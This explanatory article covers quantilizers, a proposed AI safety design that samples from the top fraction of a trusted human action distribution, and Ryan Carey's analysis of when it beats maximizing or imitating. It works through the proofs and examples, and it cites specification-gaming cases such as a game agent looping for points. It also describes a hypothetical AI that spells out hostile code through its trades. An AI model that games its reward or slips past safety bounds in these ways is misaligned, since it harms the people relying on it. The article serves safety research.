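# Ryan Carey's "When to Use Quantilization": when quantilizers do better than maximizers

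## What is a quantilizer, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent. It picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person doing the same job might take, rather than taking the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. On 5 February 2019, Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford University, published a short post, "When to use quantilization". He wanted to know which assumptions about errors in the score give a quantilizer a better worst case than both a simpler agent that maximizes the score and one that imitates the trusted distribution.

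Whether quantilizing is the best choice depends on the direction of the errors in the score. If the score can overrate an action by any amount but never underrate one, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only so far, either maximizing or imitating does better. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Even in the first case, it is often best not to quantilize at all, because the gain in score must exceed a growing hidden loss.

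### An incomplete utility function

Researchers commonly model an ideal agent as an expected-utility maximizer, or maximizer for short. A maximizer has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. For each available action, it averages these numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and then takes the action with the highest average.

Whoever writes an agent's utility function will usually leave things out. Taylor gives the example, repeated in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't mention market crashes. If the most profitable series of trades causes a crash, the agent makes those trades.

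The explicit reward, U, is the function the designer wrote, and U(a) is the score the agent expects from action a. The implicit reward, I, is whatever else the designer cares about but failed to write down. A negative value of I is a hidden loss. True performance is the sum of the two rewards, V = U + I. For the trading agent, U is profit, and I is a very large negative number for any action that crashes the market.

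Much weaker systems already fail in this way. Carey lists several cases in the paper that followed the post, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, and it never finished the race. An evolutionary algorithm that selected simulated creatures for walking speed produced creatures with large legs that fell over.

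These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Here, the law means that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once an agent optimizes the measure. Among ordinary paperclip factories, output is a fair guide to how useful a factory is to its owner. But a factory with extreme output is probably bad for its owner, who also wanted other things. Similarly, U and V may agree well over ordinary actions, but the action with the highest U is seldom ordinary. If an error in U gives a terrible action a very high score, a search for the highest U is likely to find that action.

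### Optimizing less hard

One can respond to flaws in U by writing a better U, or by accepting the flaws and building an agent that pursues U less hard. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the second approach mild optimization: the agent should achieve its goal pretty well, using plans that are clever enough, without spending further effort on the highest possible score. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) collects research problems around the stock example, a machine that can paint cars pink without also filling the reachable universe with pink cars. In the simplest version, the machine is told to paint one car pink, and a mild optimizer paints one car and stops.

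Capping the utility function does not produce this behavior. Suppose U is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be certain of success, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of leaving a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. A maximizer therefore still has a reason to keep painting spare cars.

Satisficing, which means accepting any plan above a set threshold, comes closer, but it allows mild plans without favoring them over extreme ones. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggested it for AI agents and acknowledged this flaw. Taylor and colleagues describe a satisficer told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which meets the threshold. It could also meet the threshold by building a maximizer to do the job.

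Unlike a maximizer, a quantilizer can choose any given plan only as often as the trusted distribution allows. If people would almost never delegate the task to a maximizer, a quantilizer built on human behavior will rarely do so either, however well that plan scores. MIRI applied the same reasoning to an agent that must reduce cancer deaths and could do it by giving people another fatal illness.

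*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Taylor's line of work with a reasonable intuition, that reward hacking takes more optimization pressure to discover than the desired behavior does. But it argues that limiting optimization restricts all of an agent's planning alike, which significantly reduces performance, and so the safeguard is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. Whether the loss is too great depends partly on how much protection the limit gives, which Taylor worked out for quantilizers.

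### The definition

A q-quantilizer needs the explicit reward U, a base distribution D that gives each action a probability, and a number q greater than 0 and at most 1.

1. Rank the actions by U, best first, with ties in any order.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that D gives to the actions, until the total reaches q.
3. If the last action carries the total past q, keep only the part of its probability that makes the total equal to q.
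4. Divide the probabilities kept by q, so that they sum to 1, and draw an action at random with those probabilities.

The "top 1%" in descriptions of quantilizers therefore means the top 1% of D's probability, which could be a single common action or a billion rare ones. A quantilizer never chooses an action that has zero probability under D. When q is not too small, a program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples from D, scoring them, and picking one at random from the top fraction q by score.

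Suppose U ranks three actions, A, B and C, from best to worst, and D, which describes what a person would do, gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With q = 1/4, A alone makes up the top q of D's probability, so the quantilizer always chooses it. With q = 3/8, A supplies 0.25 and B supplies the remaining 0.125. Dividing both by 0.375 gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. With q = 1/2, A and B each supply 0.25, so the quantilizer is equally likely to choose either.

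| q | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | A's probability as a multiple of its probability under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 8/3 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from D unchanged, so it imitates D. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer, but only over the actions that D could have produced. In this small example, it is already a maximizer at q = 1/4.

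### The bound on hidden loss

In the last column of the table, the multiple is always 1/q. Taylor's first result is that no action, in any such problem, can exceed this multiple. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a. The claim is that

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Actions above the cut-off have Q(a) = D(a)/q by construction, and actions below it have Q(a) = 0. Call the cut-off action m, and let T be the total probability under D of everything above it. The remaining q − T comes from m, so Q(m) = (q − T)/q. Since the running total reaches q at m, T + D(m) is at least q, so q − T is at most D(m). Hence Q(m) ≤ D(m)/q as well.

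Now suppose that I is never positive, so that U can overrate an action but not underrate it, and let h(a) = −I(a) be the hidden loss of action a. Suppose also that the expected hidden loss under D is at most k. Then, summing over all actions,

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]h(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a) ≤ k/q.

So the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times the limit for D, and its expected V is at least its expected U minus k/q. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 10 times that of the people it draws on, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The first inequality in that line holds only because h is never negative. The bound covers a single choice, and the factors can multiply over several separate choices.

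The bound is tight. If A in the example has a hidden loss of 4 and B and C have none, the expected loss under D is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The 1/4-quantilizer always picks A, so it loses 4. If the same loss were on C instead, it would lose nothing.

### Why no other strategy scores higher within the bound

Taylor's second result shows that, among all strategies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of D for every non-negative cost function, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U.

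The first step shows that the condition on costs caps the probability of each action, so every permitted strategy S has S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. Suppose instead that S(b) > D(b)/q for some action b. If the cost is 1 for b and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is D(b) under D and S(b) under S. Since S(b) is more than 1/q times D(b), S breaks the condition.

What remains is to get the most U under these caps. Intuitively, one should fill the best action to its cap, then the next best, and continue until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does. For the algebra, let M be the score of the cut-off action, U(m). Since the probabilities in Q and in S both sum to 1, subtracting M from every score leaves the difference between the two strategies unchanged:

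Σ Q(a)U(a) − Σ S(a)U(a) = Σ [Q(a) − S(a)] × [U(a) − M].

Above the cut-off, Q(a) equals the cap, so Q(a) − S(a) is at least zero. U(a) − M is also at least zero, so their product is too. Below the cut-off, Q(a) is zero, so Q(a) − S(a) is at most zero. U(a) − M is also at most zero, so the product is again at least zero. At the cut-off, U(a) − M is zero, so the product is zero. No term in the sum is negative, so S cannot do better than the quantilizer.

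Neither proof uses any information about which actions carry the hidden losses. The cost condition has to hold for every non-negative cost function, including the one an adversary would pick after seeing the strategy. That adversary would put the entire hidden loss on the action whose probability the strategy raises most relative to D. A maximizer puts all its probability on one action. If people would take that action one time in a million, the adversary can make the maximizer's expected hidden loss a million times that of D. A quantilizer raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so its expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times that of D.

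*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the point with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. If there are a thousand apples, a random pick has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the rotten one. A random pick from the hundred best-looking apples has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance, even if the rotten apple looks the best of all. Always taking the best-looking apple gives no such guarantee. The chooser doesn't have to inspect any particular apple, but does have to know that the heap is mostly sound. Similarly, a quantilizer's guarantee depends on knowing that the average hidden loss under D is small.

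### From Taylor's papers to Carey's post

The optimality proof above is adapted from a post by Taylor, with a slightly simpler cost function. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates the post to 28 September 2015. The bibliography dblp lists the full paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", in the 2016 technical report of the AAAI conference's workshop on AI, ethics and society. In a second post, dated 9 January 2016, Taylor made the link to Goodhart's law explicit by treating U as an estimate of the true utility whose average error over D is small, and letting an adversary choose where the error falls. The best response is then either to do nothing or to quantilize for some value of q.

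A few later papers used or extended quantilization. Tom Everitt and colleagues used it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a study of agents that learn from faulty reward signals. In April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended it to sequences of decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* and gave an algorithm showing that quantilizing in that setting is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimizing. Carey also mentions roboticists who reinvented the method in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world, without much analysis of why it worked.

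Carey's post opened by complaining that the field had neglected quantilization, which Carey rated among the best innovations AI safety had produced. Carey thought this was partly because researchers were unsure which formal problem it solves that other algorithms do not. Carey therefore proposed the robust reward problem, which is to find the strategy with the highest guaranteed V when I could be any function that stays within stated limits and makes the expected hidden loss under D no more than k. Taylor's theorems cover the case in which I is never positive. Other limits on I are possible, and under some of them the quantilizer loses its advantage.

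## When does quantilizing beat maximizing or imitating?

### The robust reward problem

Carey defines a robust reward problem as a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a base distribution D that comes from human demonstrations, and a family of functions that the implicit reward I might be. The agent knows the family but not which function in it is the true one. It chooses a strategy S, which gives each action a probability, and then draws an action from S.

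If I could be any function at all, every action might be a disaster and no strategy could guarantee anything. Carey therefore considers only functions whose average over actions drawn from D is at least −k:

E_D[I] ≥ −k.

The reasoning behind this condition is that a teacher who forgets to write down a requirement should still meet it when demonstrating the task. For example, a driving instructor who never mentions cyclists still steers around them when demonstrating how to drive.

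In symbols, the highest guaranteed V is

max over S of (min over I of E_S[U + I]).

A discussion under Carey's post, *When to use quantilization*, applies this to hiring a teacher by test scores. The school picks at random from those who score above some threshold. This works well if the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance", meaning high scores that don't reflect good teaching. But if the teachers know how the school will choose, they may all exploit the test as much as they can, and then nobody can assign k a value.

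The example used from here on has ten actions, each with probability 0.1 under D. Their U values are the integers from 1 to 10, which average 5.5, and k is 0.5. Since E_D[V] = E_D[U] + E_D[I], an imitator's expected V is guaranteed to be at least 5.5 − 0.5 = 5.0. This bound uses only the condition on D, so it holds whatever other limits apply to I. Any other strategy has to beat 5.0 to be worth using.

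### Hidden losses only

In Taylor's original setting, I is never positive, and a q-quantilizer is guaranteed at least

E_Q[U] − k/q.

(Some web copies of the post drop the fraction bars, so E[I]/q appears there as E[I]q.)

No other strategy has a better guarantee. Take any strategy S that takes only actions with nonzero probability under D, and let b be the action whose probability S raises most relative to D. An adversary who knows S puts the entire hidden loss on b, with I(b) = −k/D(b). If S(b)/D(b) = 1/q, the expected I under S is −k/q, so S can guarantee no more than E_S[U] − k/q. By Taylor's second result, the q-quantilizer has an expected U at least as high as S's, so its guarantee is at least as good.

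In the example, a 0.5-quantilizer picks among the actions that score 6 to 10. Their average is 8 and the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which leaves a guarantee of 7.0. The best choice is q = 0.3, where the average is 9, the penalty is 1.67 and the guarantee is 7.33. With q = 0.1, the agent always takes the action that scores 10, but the penalty of 5 lowers its guarantee to 5.0, no better than imitation.

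### Choosing q

Carey doesn't give a procedure for finding the best q, but one can derive it from the bound. Let G be the guarantee of a q-quantilizer. Multiplying by q gives

qG = (the sum of D(a)U(a) over the actions kept) − k.

Now add the next action in the ranking, with probability d and score u. The right-hand side grows by du, so the new guarantee is

(qG + du)/(q + d).

This is a weighted average of G and u, so it is higher than G exactly when u is higher than G. The agent should therefore go down the ranking, adding actions as long as their U exceeds the current guarantee. In the example, the top action alone guarantees 5.0. The next action scores 9, so adding it raises the guarantee to 7.0, and adding the one that scores 8 raises it to 7.33. The next action scores 7, which is below 7.33, so the agent should stop before adding it. The remaining actions score lower still and would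 reduce the guarantee further.

Imitation is best when even the lowest-scoring action is worth adding, which happens once

k ≥ E_D[U] − min U.

In the example, the right-hand side is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, which is nine times the assumed k. At the other extreme, if k is 0.1 or less, the top action alone guarantees at least 9. Adding the second-best action then cannot help, so the agent should maximize.

Carey remarks in *When to use quantilization* that imitation will be optimal for many reward functions, and that quantilizing does better only if some fairly common actions substantially outperform the average. Under the rule, imitation is best for any k if U is the same for every action, because the gap between the average and the worst score is then zero. But a single very bad action with a correctly low U can make quantilizing better. If the lowest score in the example were −89 instead of 1, the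 gap would be 85.5, and leaving that action out would be better than imitating for any k below 85.5.

So imitation is probably strictly the best choice less often than Carey suggests, but it will often be nearly the best. With the original scores and k = 4, the best quantilizer has q = 0.9 and a guarantee of 1.56, compared with 1.5 for imitation. A large k is plausible, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden loss of 4,500 gives k = 4.5.

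All of this assumes that the designer can estimate k. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen objects to choosing q by deciding how much hidden cost is acceptable, since designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen would rather derive q from a measured limit on the error in the agent's estimate of utility, which designers could get by checking the estimate on examples they held back when building it. Without such examples, designers could use a limit from learning theory, but it might be loose. Gillen cites a classifier for handwritten digits with a theoretical error bound of about 16%, roughly nine times its estimated true error of 1.8%. In the ten-action example, a bound nine times too high would put k at 4.5 instead of 0.5, and a designer who relied on it would imitate all ten actions instead of choosing among the top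 three.

### The danger of settling on one action

Carey's post says that a maximizer incurs an infinite hidden loss for any k above zero. In the example, however, the maximizer's expected hidden loss is at most 5, because there are only ten actions. An agent that always takes action a can lose at most k/D(a), and here D(a) is 0.1. If each action came in a hundred equally likely variants with the same score, each variant would have a probability of 0.001. The maximizer could then lose up to 500, while the bound for a 0.3-quantilizer would stay at 1.67.

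In a continuous action space, such as all possible angles of a robot's arm, each exact action typically has zero probability under D. The adversary can then attach any loss to the maximizer's choice without changing the average loss under D. Shrinking q toward zero doesn't solve this, because the penalty k/q grows without limit, and expected U cannot grow that fast if U has a finite average under D.

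The same thing happens, even with finitely many actions, if the agent takes an action outside the support of D (one the demonstrators would never take), because the condition on D doesn't limit hidden losses there. A maximizer can pick such an action, but a quantilizer never does.

It might seem that an agent could avoid the problem by giving some weight to imitation, for example by choosing the action with the highest value of

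U(a) + λ log D(a),

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the agent favors common actions. (The post has a minus sign before the log term, which would favor rare actions and must be a slip.) But this agent also settles on one action. In the example, all ten actions are equally common, so the log term makes no difference and the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer. In a continuous space, its loss has no limit either.

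As far as Carey knew in 2019, all published methods for combining reinforcement learning with demonstrations were variations on such a weighted sum. One starts with pure imitation, and another ignores demonstrations that do worse than the system's own expected performance. Their designers weren't trying to handle errors in the reward function, and in Carey's analysis such errors can lead to arbitrarily large losses with these methods.

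### Limited hidden gains

Now let U underrate actions as well, but only up to a known amount, so that I is at most c. One can reduce this to the previous case by moving c from the implicit reward to the explicit one:

V = (U + c) + (I − c).

The second bracket is never positive, and its average under D is at least −(k + c). The earlier result therefore applies with k + c in place of k. A quantilizer is still the best strategy, and its guarantee is

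E_Q[U] + c − (k + c)/q, which equals E_Q[U] − [k/q + c(1 − q)/q].

The extra penalty is needed because the condition limits only the average of I, so hidden gains on some actions leave room for larger hidden losses on others. With c = 1, the adversary can give nine of the ten actions a hidden gain of 1 and the tenth a hidden loss of 14, while keeping the average under D at −0.5. A 0.5-quantilizer that has the tenth action among its five choices picks it one time in five, so its expected I is 0.8 − 2.8 = −2 and its guarantee falls from 7.0 to 6.0.

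That is now the best guarantee available, and a 0.6-quantilizer matches it. The guarantee for q = 0.3, previously the best choice, drops to 5.0. The best q rises with c, and by the rule above, imitation is best once k + c reaches 4.5. So in this example, quantilizing stops being useful once U might underrate an action by 4.

### Limited hidden losses

In the reverse situation, U can underrate an action without limit but can overrate it by at most c, so I is at least −c. The maximizer is then guaranteed at least max U − c, and the imitator is still guaranteed at least E_D[U] − k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two numbers.

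For the proof, let λ now stand for the smallest ratio S(a)/D(a) among the actions that D can produce, and let m be the action that has this ratio. One can then write S as a mixture that follows D with probability λ and otherwise follows some other strategy, S′, which never picks m. The adversary sets I to −c on every action except m, and gives m whatever hidden reward brings the average under D to −k. (This works if c is at least k. If c is smaller, the adversary simply sets I to −c everywhere, and maximizing is best.) The expected V of S is then

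λ(E_D[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(E_S′[U] − c).

E_S′[U] is at most max U, so this is at most a weighted average of the imitator's and the maximizer's guarantees. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two.

Theorem 8 in Carey's paper mistakenly states that both numbers limit every strategy, and the proof ends with the claim that a weighted average can't be greater than either. In the example, with c = 3, the maximizer is guaranteed 7, which is more than the imitator's 5.0. The theorem should refer to the larger number, and Carey's conclusion still holds with that correction.

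Whether maximizing or imitating is better depends on c. In the example, maximizing is better when c is below 5. With c = 8, maximizing guarantees only 2, so the agent should imitate.

A quantilizer does badly here because of the actions it leaves out. With q = 0.9, it drops only the action that scores 1. If c = 8, the adversary can put a hidden gain of 67 on that action and a hidden loss of 8 on each of the others, and the average under D is still −0.5. The quantilizer gets all of the losses and none of the gain, so its guarantee is 6 − 8 = −2, compared with 5.0 if it had kept all ten actions.

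### No limit in either direction

If hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from D is fatal to the guarantee. A strategy that differs from D must take some action x more often than D does and some other action y less often. The adversary puts a loss of α/D(x) on x and a gain of α/D(y) on y. These cancel under D. Under S, the expected implicit reward is

−α[S(x)/D(x) − S(y)/D(y)].

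The bracket is positive, so the adversary can make the result as bad as it likes by increasing α. Only a perfect copy of D has a guarantee, which is E_D[U] − k. The proof works for any difference in probability, however small. An agent that has learned to imitate D from a finite set of demonstrations will almost certainly differ from it somewhere, so strictly speaking it has no guarantee.

Here are the guarantees in the example for four strategies. The 0.1-quantilizer always takes the top action, so it is also the maximizer.

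| Strategy | I at most 0 | I at most 1 | I at least −3 | I at least −8 | No limits on I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| q = 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | none |
| q = 0.3 | 7.33 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Maximize (q = 0.1) | 5.0 | −4.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | none |

### Limiting the size of the error instead

One might conclude from the last column that quantilizers cannot cope with errors in both directions. But that result depends on how Carey states the condition on D. In the January 2016 post on Goodhart's law, Taylor instead limits the average absolute error:

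E_D[|U − V|] ≤ k, or equivalently E_D[|I|] ≤ k.

Carey's condition lets a hidden gain cancel a hidden loss, while Taylor's adds their sizes. Suppose one action in the example has a hidden loss of 1,000 and another has a hidden gain of 1,000. The average of I under D is zero, which satisfies Carey's condition, but the average of |I| is 200, which violates Taylor's condition with k = 0.5.

The k/q guarantee then survives errors in both directions. The absolute error is never negative, so the 1/q bound applies to it, and

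E_Q[I] ≥ −E_Q[|I|] ≥ −E_D[|I|]/q ≥ −k/q.

An adversary facing this condition would never make V higher than U, because that would use up permitted error without hurting the agent. The worst cases are therefore the same as when I is never positive, and the first column of the table still applies. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, for a value of zero. With k = 6, the best quantilizer in the example is the imitator, which is guaranteed only −0.5, so the agent should do nothing.

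To rely on this guarantee, a designer has to know that the demonstrators' hidden effects under D are small, or large only very rarely. It is no longer enough to know that they balance out on average.

Other ways of measuring the error lead to other strategies. Alex Appel (Diffractor) derives a family of them in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. A limit on the average absolute error gives a quantilizer. A limit on the average squared error gives an agent that raises an action's probability in proportion to how far its U lies above a threshold. If the threshold in the example were 7, this agent would choose the actions scoring 8, 9 and 10 in the ratio 1:2:3, whereas a 0.3-quantilizer chooses them equally often. If the error on every action has the same limit, the agent should maximize within the support of D, since no action is more suspect than any other. Gillen's measure of error,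 which uses the log of the probability that the agent's model assigns to the true utility, often, but not always, gives a quantilizer.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study a similar worst-case problem for reinforcement learning. They assume a known correlation between the written reward and the true reward under a reference policy, which plays the role of D. Their solution subtracts a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the agent's departures from the reference policy, rather than capping how much more often the agent may do something than the reference policy does. The worst-case reward can still be "arbitrarily poor" in situations that the reference policy never reaches, as in Carey's analysis.

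## Can the assumptions be met, and what did the experiments find?

Quantilizing has the best guarantee when people's own actions carry little hidden loss and U doesn't underrate actions by much. At the end of *When to use quantilization*, Carey asks which real tasks are like that, and gives four conditions:

1. It is enough for the AI to do better than a human demonstrator by some small factor, 1/q.
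2. Everything important is either in U or in the demonstrations.
3. The AI does not make very large, unseen benefits rarer.
4. U rises steeply enough to make it worth departing from imitation.

Carey hoped that some important tasks would meet all four, but thought the question was still open and mainly needed experiments.

### How much better than people?

A q-quantilizer can do something at most 1/q times as often as people do it. If people succeed at a task one time in a hundred, a 0.01-quantilizer can succeed every time, provided U ranks the successes at the top. If they succeed one time in a billion, the same quantilizer succeeds at most one time in ten million. So quantilizing suits tasks that people already sometimes do well.

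Lowering q also brings diminishing returns. If the U values of human actions are normally distributed, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one-millionth about 4.9. To gain the extra 2.2 standard deviations, the designer has to let the limit on hidden loss rise from a hundred times the human level to a million times.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed both Taylor's paper and Carey's post in 2019, described quantilizing as a way to amplify human abilities. It limits how far the result can drift from what people want, but each round allows more drift, so one can't keep repeating it to reach whatever level of ability one wants. Shah thought people might get past this limit by learning from quantilizers and becoming more capable while remaining as safe as before, which would give the next quantilizers better demonstrations to draw on.

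### Where does the base distribution come from?

The second condition means that k must be small, and k depends on D. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the error under them. The usual answer is that D describes what people do. But a person takes only one action in each situation, so in practice a designer would have to train a model to predict the person's actions and use its predictions as D.

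A reader of Shah's review objected that a very good model of the person would leave a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from, because it would predict one action with near certainty. If the model gives that action a probability of 99.9% and every alternative has a higher U, a 0.1-quantilizer makes the alternatives ten times as likely but still takes the predicted action 99% of the time. To change the agent's behavior much, q would have to be close to 0.001, and the agent's hidden loss could then be up to about a thousand times the person's.

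A poorer model would offer more variety, but as the reader pointed out, the variety would come more from the model's mistakes than from the person. Suppose 1% of the model's probability falls on actions that no person would take, and U overrates them all enough to rank them above every other action. They would then fill the entire top 1%, so a 0.01-quantilizer would never act as a person would, and an estimate of k based on real people could not be used to predict its hidden losses.

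Shah admitted to having no great answer, but suggested asking the model what the person would do under slightly different circumstances and pooling the answers. People pass over many plans because they never thought of them, not because they judged them bad. The options might come in another order, the room might be a little warmer, or the person might have just thought of some random words. Changing the temperature would be a bad idea if the person were deciding whether to wear a jacket, but Shah expected the method to work in most cases, perhaps with different variations for different kinds of task.

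Another suggestion in the same discussion was to avoid modeling human behavior and instead make an action more probable the smaller its measured side effects are. But the designer would then have to trust that measure, without any record of how such actions had turned out when people took them.

Imitation can also fail because the AI and the person work differently. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an AI that can solve a Sudoku, but not in the way a person would. If it learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, its imitations will rarely be correct solutions, so a quantilizer that selects from them will rarely solve the puzzle. Carey considers the guarantees very weak when D is a language model trained on human writing.

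### Benefits that nobody wrote down

Taylor raised the possibility that most ordinary actions are very good or very bad because of butterfly effects, the large and distant consequences of small causes. Leaving home five minutes late changes whom a person meets and, over decades, may change who is born. Large hidden losses and gains would then roughly cancel out under D, but a quantilizer might keep most of the losses without the gains.

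How much this matters in practice depends on whether the ranking by U is related to the distant effects. If it isn't, the top-ranked actions should have about the same mix of good and bad distant effects as the rest, so choosing among them doesn't make those effects worse on average. The guarantee still fails, because it has to cover the case in which all the gains lie among the actions the agent leaves out. Taylor had in mind a superintelligent AI that could predict which actions would turn out well, and with such an AI it is harder to assume that the ranking and the effects are unrelated.

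In *When to use quantilization*, Carey treats a fully general, autonomous task as having no limit on benefit or harm, since an AI's actions could bring astronomical amounts of either. In this case, only an exact imitator has a guarantee. Carey suggests that one could still work on systems that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulations, or factored cognition, which splits a hard question into many small ones, but thinks such systems could basically only think faster than people, not better.

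Shah was less worried. If a quantilizer stopped producing some benefit that people used to produce, its overseers could notice, turn it off and add the benefit to U. They couldn't do this for benefits they didn't know about, but Shah was willing to lose those. This seems a good answer for an AI that does a job people understand, such as running a warehouse, as long as the overseers notice before the damage is permanent. It doesn't help with butterfly effects, which overseers can't see, so whether to accept it depends largely on whether benefits that nobody knows about should count.

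### When high scores are bad

Even with a well-chosen D, a quantilizer needs some actions that both score well and are good. The researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a case with no such actions, where the only way to get a high U is to incur a high hidden loss. Any agent that pursues U, including a quantilizer, then does terribly. Armstrong thinks this mainly shows that the designer chose a terrible U.

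The ten-action example shows how this fits with Taylor's theorems. Suppose the actions that score 8, 9 and 10 each have a hidden loss of 20. The 0.3-quantilizer chooses among these three, so its expected V is 9 − 20 = −11, while an imitator gets 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. The theorems still hold because k is now 6, and at that value the rule for choosing q already recommends imitation. The danger is that the designer believes k is 0.5 and sets q to 0.3.

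Armstrong also points out that a quantilizer can fail even when good actions exist. If q is too large, it includes too many mediocre actions, and if q is too small, only the harmful ones at the very top remain. A designer who tunes q by watching U will see only improvement as q falls. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance may seem to keep improving until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

Some known failures look more favorable for quantilizers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports that in the boat race Carey cites, going in circles scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. An agent that gave up about 20% of its score could therefore choose from a large range of winning strategies.

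Armstrong suggests instead picking at random among the actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum, however rare those actions are under D. This avoids mediocre actions, but it is more likely to leave only harmful ones to choose from. It also loses the 1/q bound, since all the actions near the maximum might be ones that people almost never take. Armstrong thinks the design would work best with a capped U and an easy, safe way to reach the cap. For example, an AI that has wire-making machinery and only has to make one paperclip probably has many safe plans that score about as well as possible.

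### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's bound covers a single choice, but most useful tasks involve many. Taylor illustrates the problem with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and D makes all numbers equally likely. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 12.5% always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1, which people would do only one time in 64. If all the hidden loss falls on those pairs, the agent's expected loss is 64 times that of D.

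Suppose instead that the agent treats the pair as one action and picks from the top 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. One in eight of these has both numbers above 0.875, so the expected loss is only 8 times that of D. The average total score falls from 1.875 to about 1.67, compared with 1 for an imitator.

When an agent makes n separate decisions, the limit on its hidden loss is (1/q)ⁿ times the hidden loss of D. With q = 0.5, ten decisions give a factor of 1,024. To keep the factor at 8 over ten decisions, the agent would need a q of about 0.81 for each, which is close to imitating D.

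The factor doesn't grow if the hidden loss is the sum of a separate loss for each decision, but Taylor gives an example in which that assumption would be disastrous. An AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and D makes both equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could use its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under D, so adding up the losses from each trade would suggest that the AI's expected loss was at most twice D's. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome, and thinks that doing so is usually not dangerous. The open problem is to find an assumption that is weak enough to be safe but still permits quantilizing each decision independently.

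Shah's solution is to treat an entire plan as one action. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million would then choose a plan about as good as the best of a million human plans. If human plans cause a disaster one time in a billion, the quantilizer's plan would cause it at most one time in a thousand. Shah thought this would quite plausibly rule out really bad outcomes. But simple sampling would have to generate and score about a million plans to find one that qualifies, and the model of human planning would have to be accurate even about one-in-a-billion events.

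Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 work takes another approach. It assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. Every state has a reward and may also have a hidden cost, and both add up over time. In the worst case, the hidden cost depends on the state that the agent visits most often relative to how often a trusted policy would visit it, so the limit doesn't multiply with every step. Kosoy proved that a best policy always exists, and that it can depend on the current state alone if later rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step. But each cost has to belong to a single state. In the trading example, each state would therefore have to include the contents of the file, and a million bits can have 2^1,000,000 different values.

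Everitt and colleagues assume instead that at most m of the N states report a false reward. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This is closer to Armstrong's alternative than to Taylor's original, since the cut-off is a score and there are no human demonstrations. If n states pass the cut-off, the agent has a chance of at least 1 − m/n of landing on an honest one. With rewards between 0 and 1, and good states common enough, the best choice of δ limits the average shortfall from the ideal to

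1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are false, this is about 0.06.

That result requires an agent that can stay in any state it chooses. An agent that can't must choose among policies, and picking at random from the high-scoring ones may not help, because they may all get their reward from the same false state by different routes. The general version therefore chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states. Its guarantee is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time traveling between good states can meet only a very low cut-off. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use.

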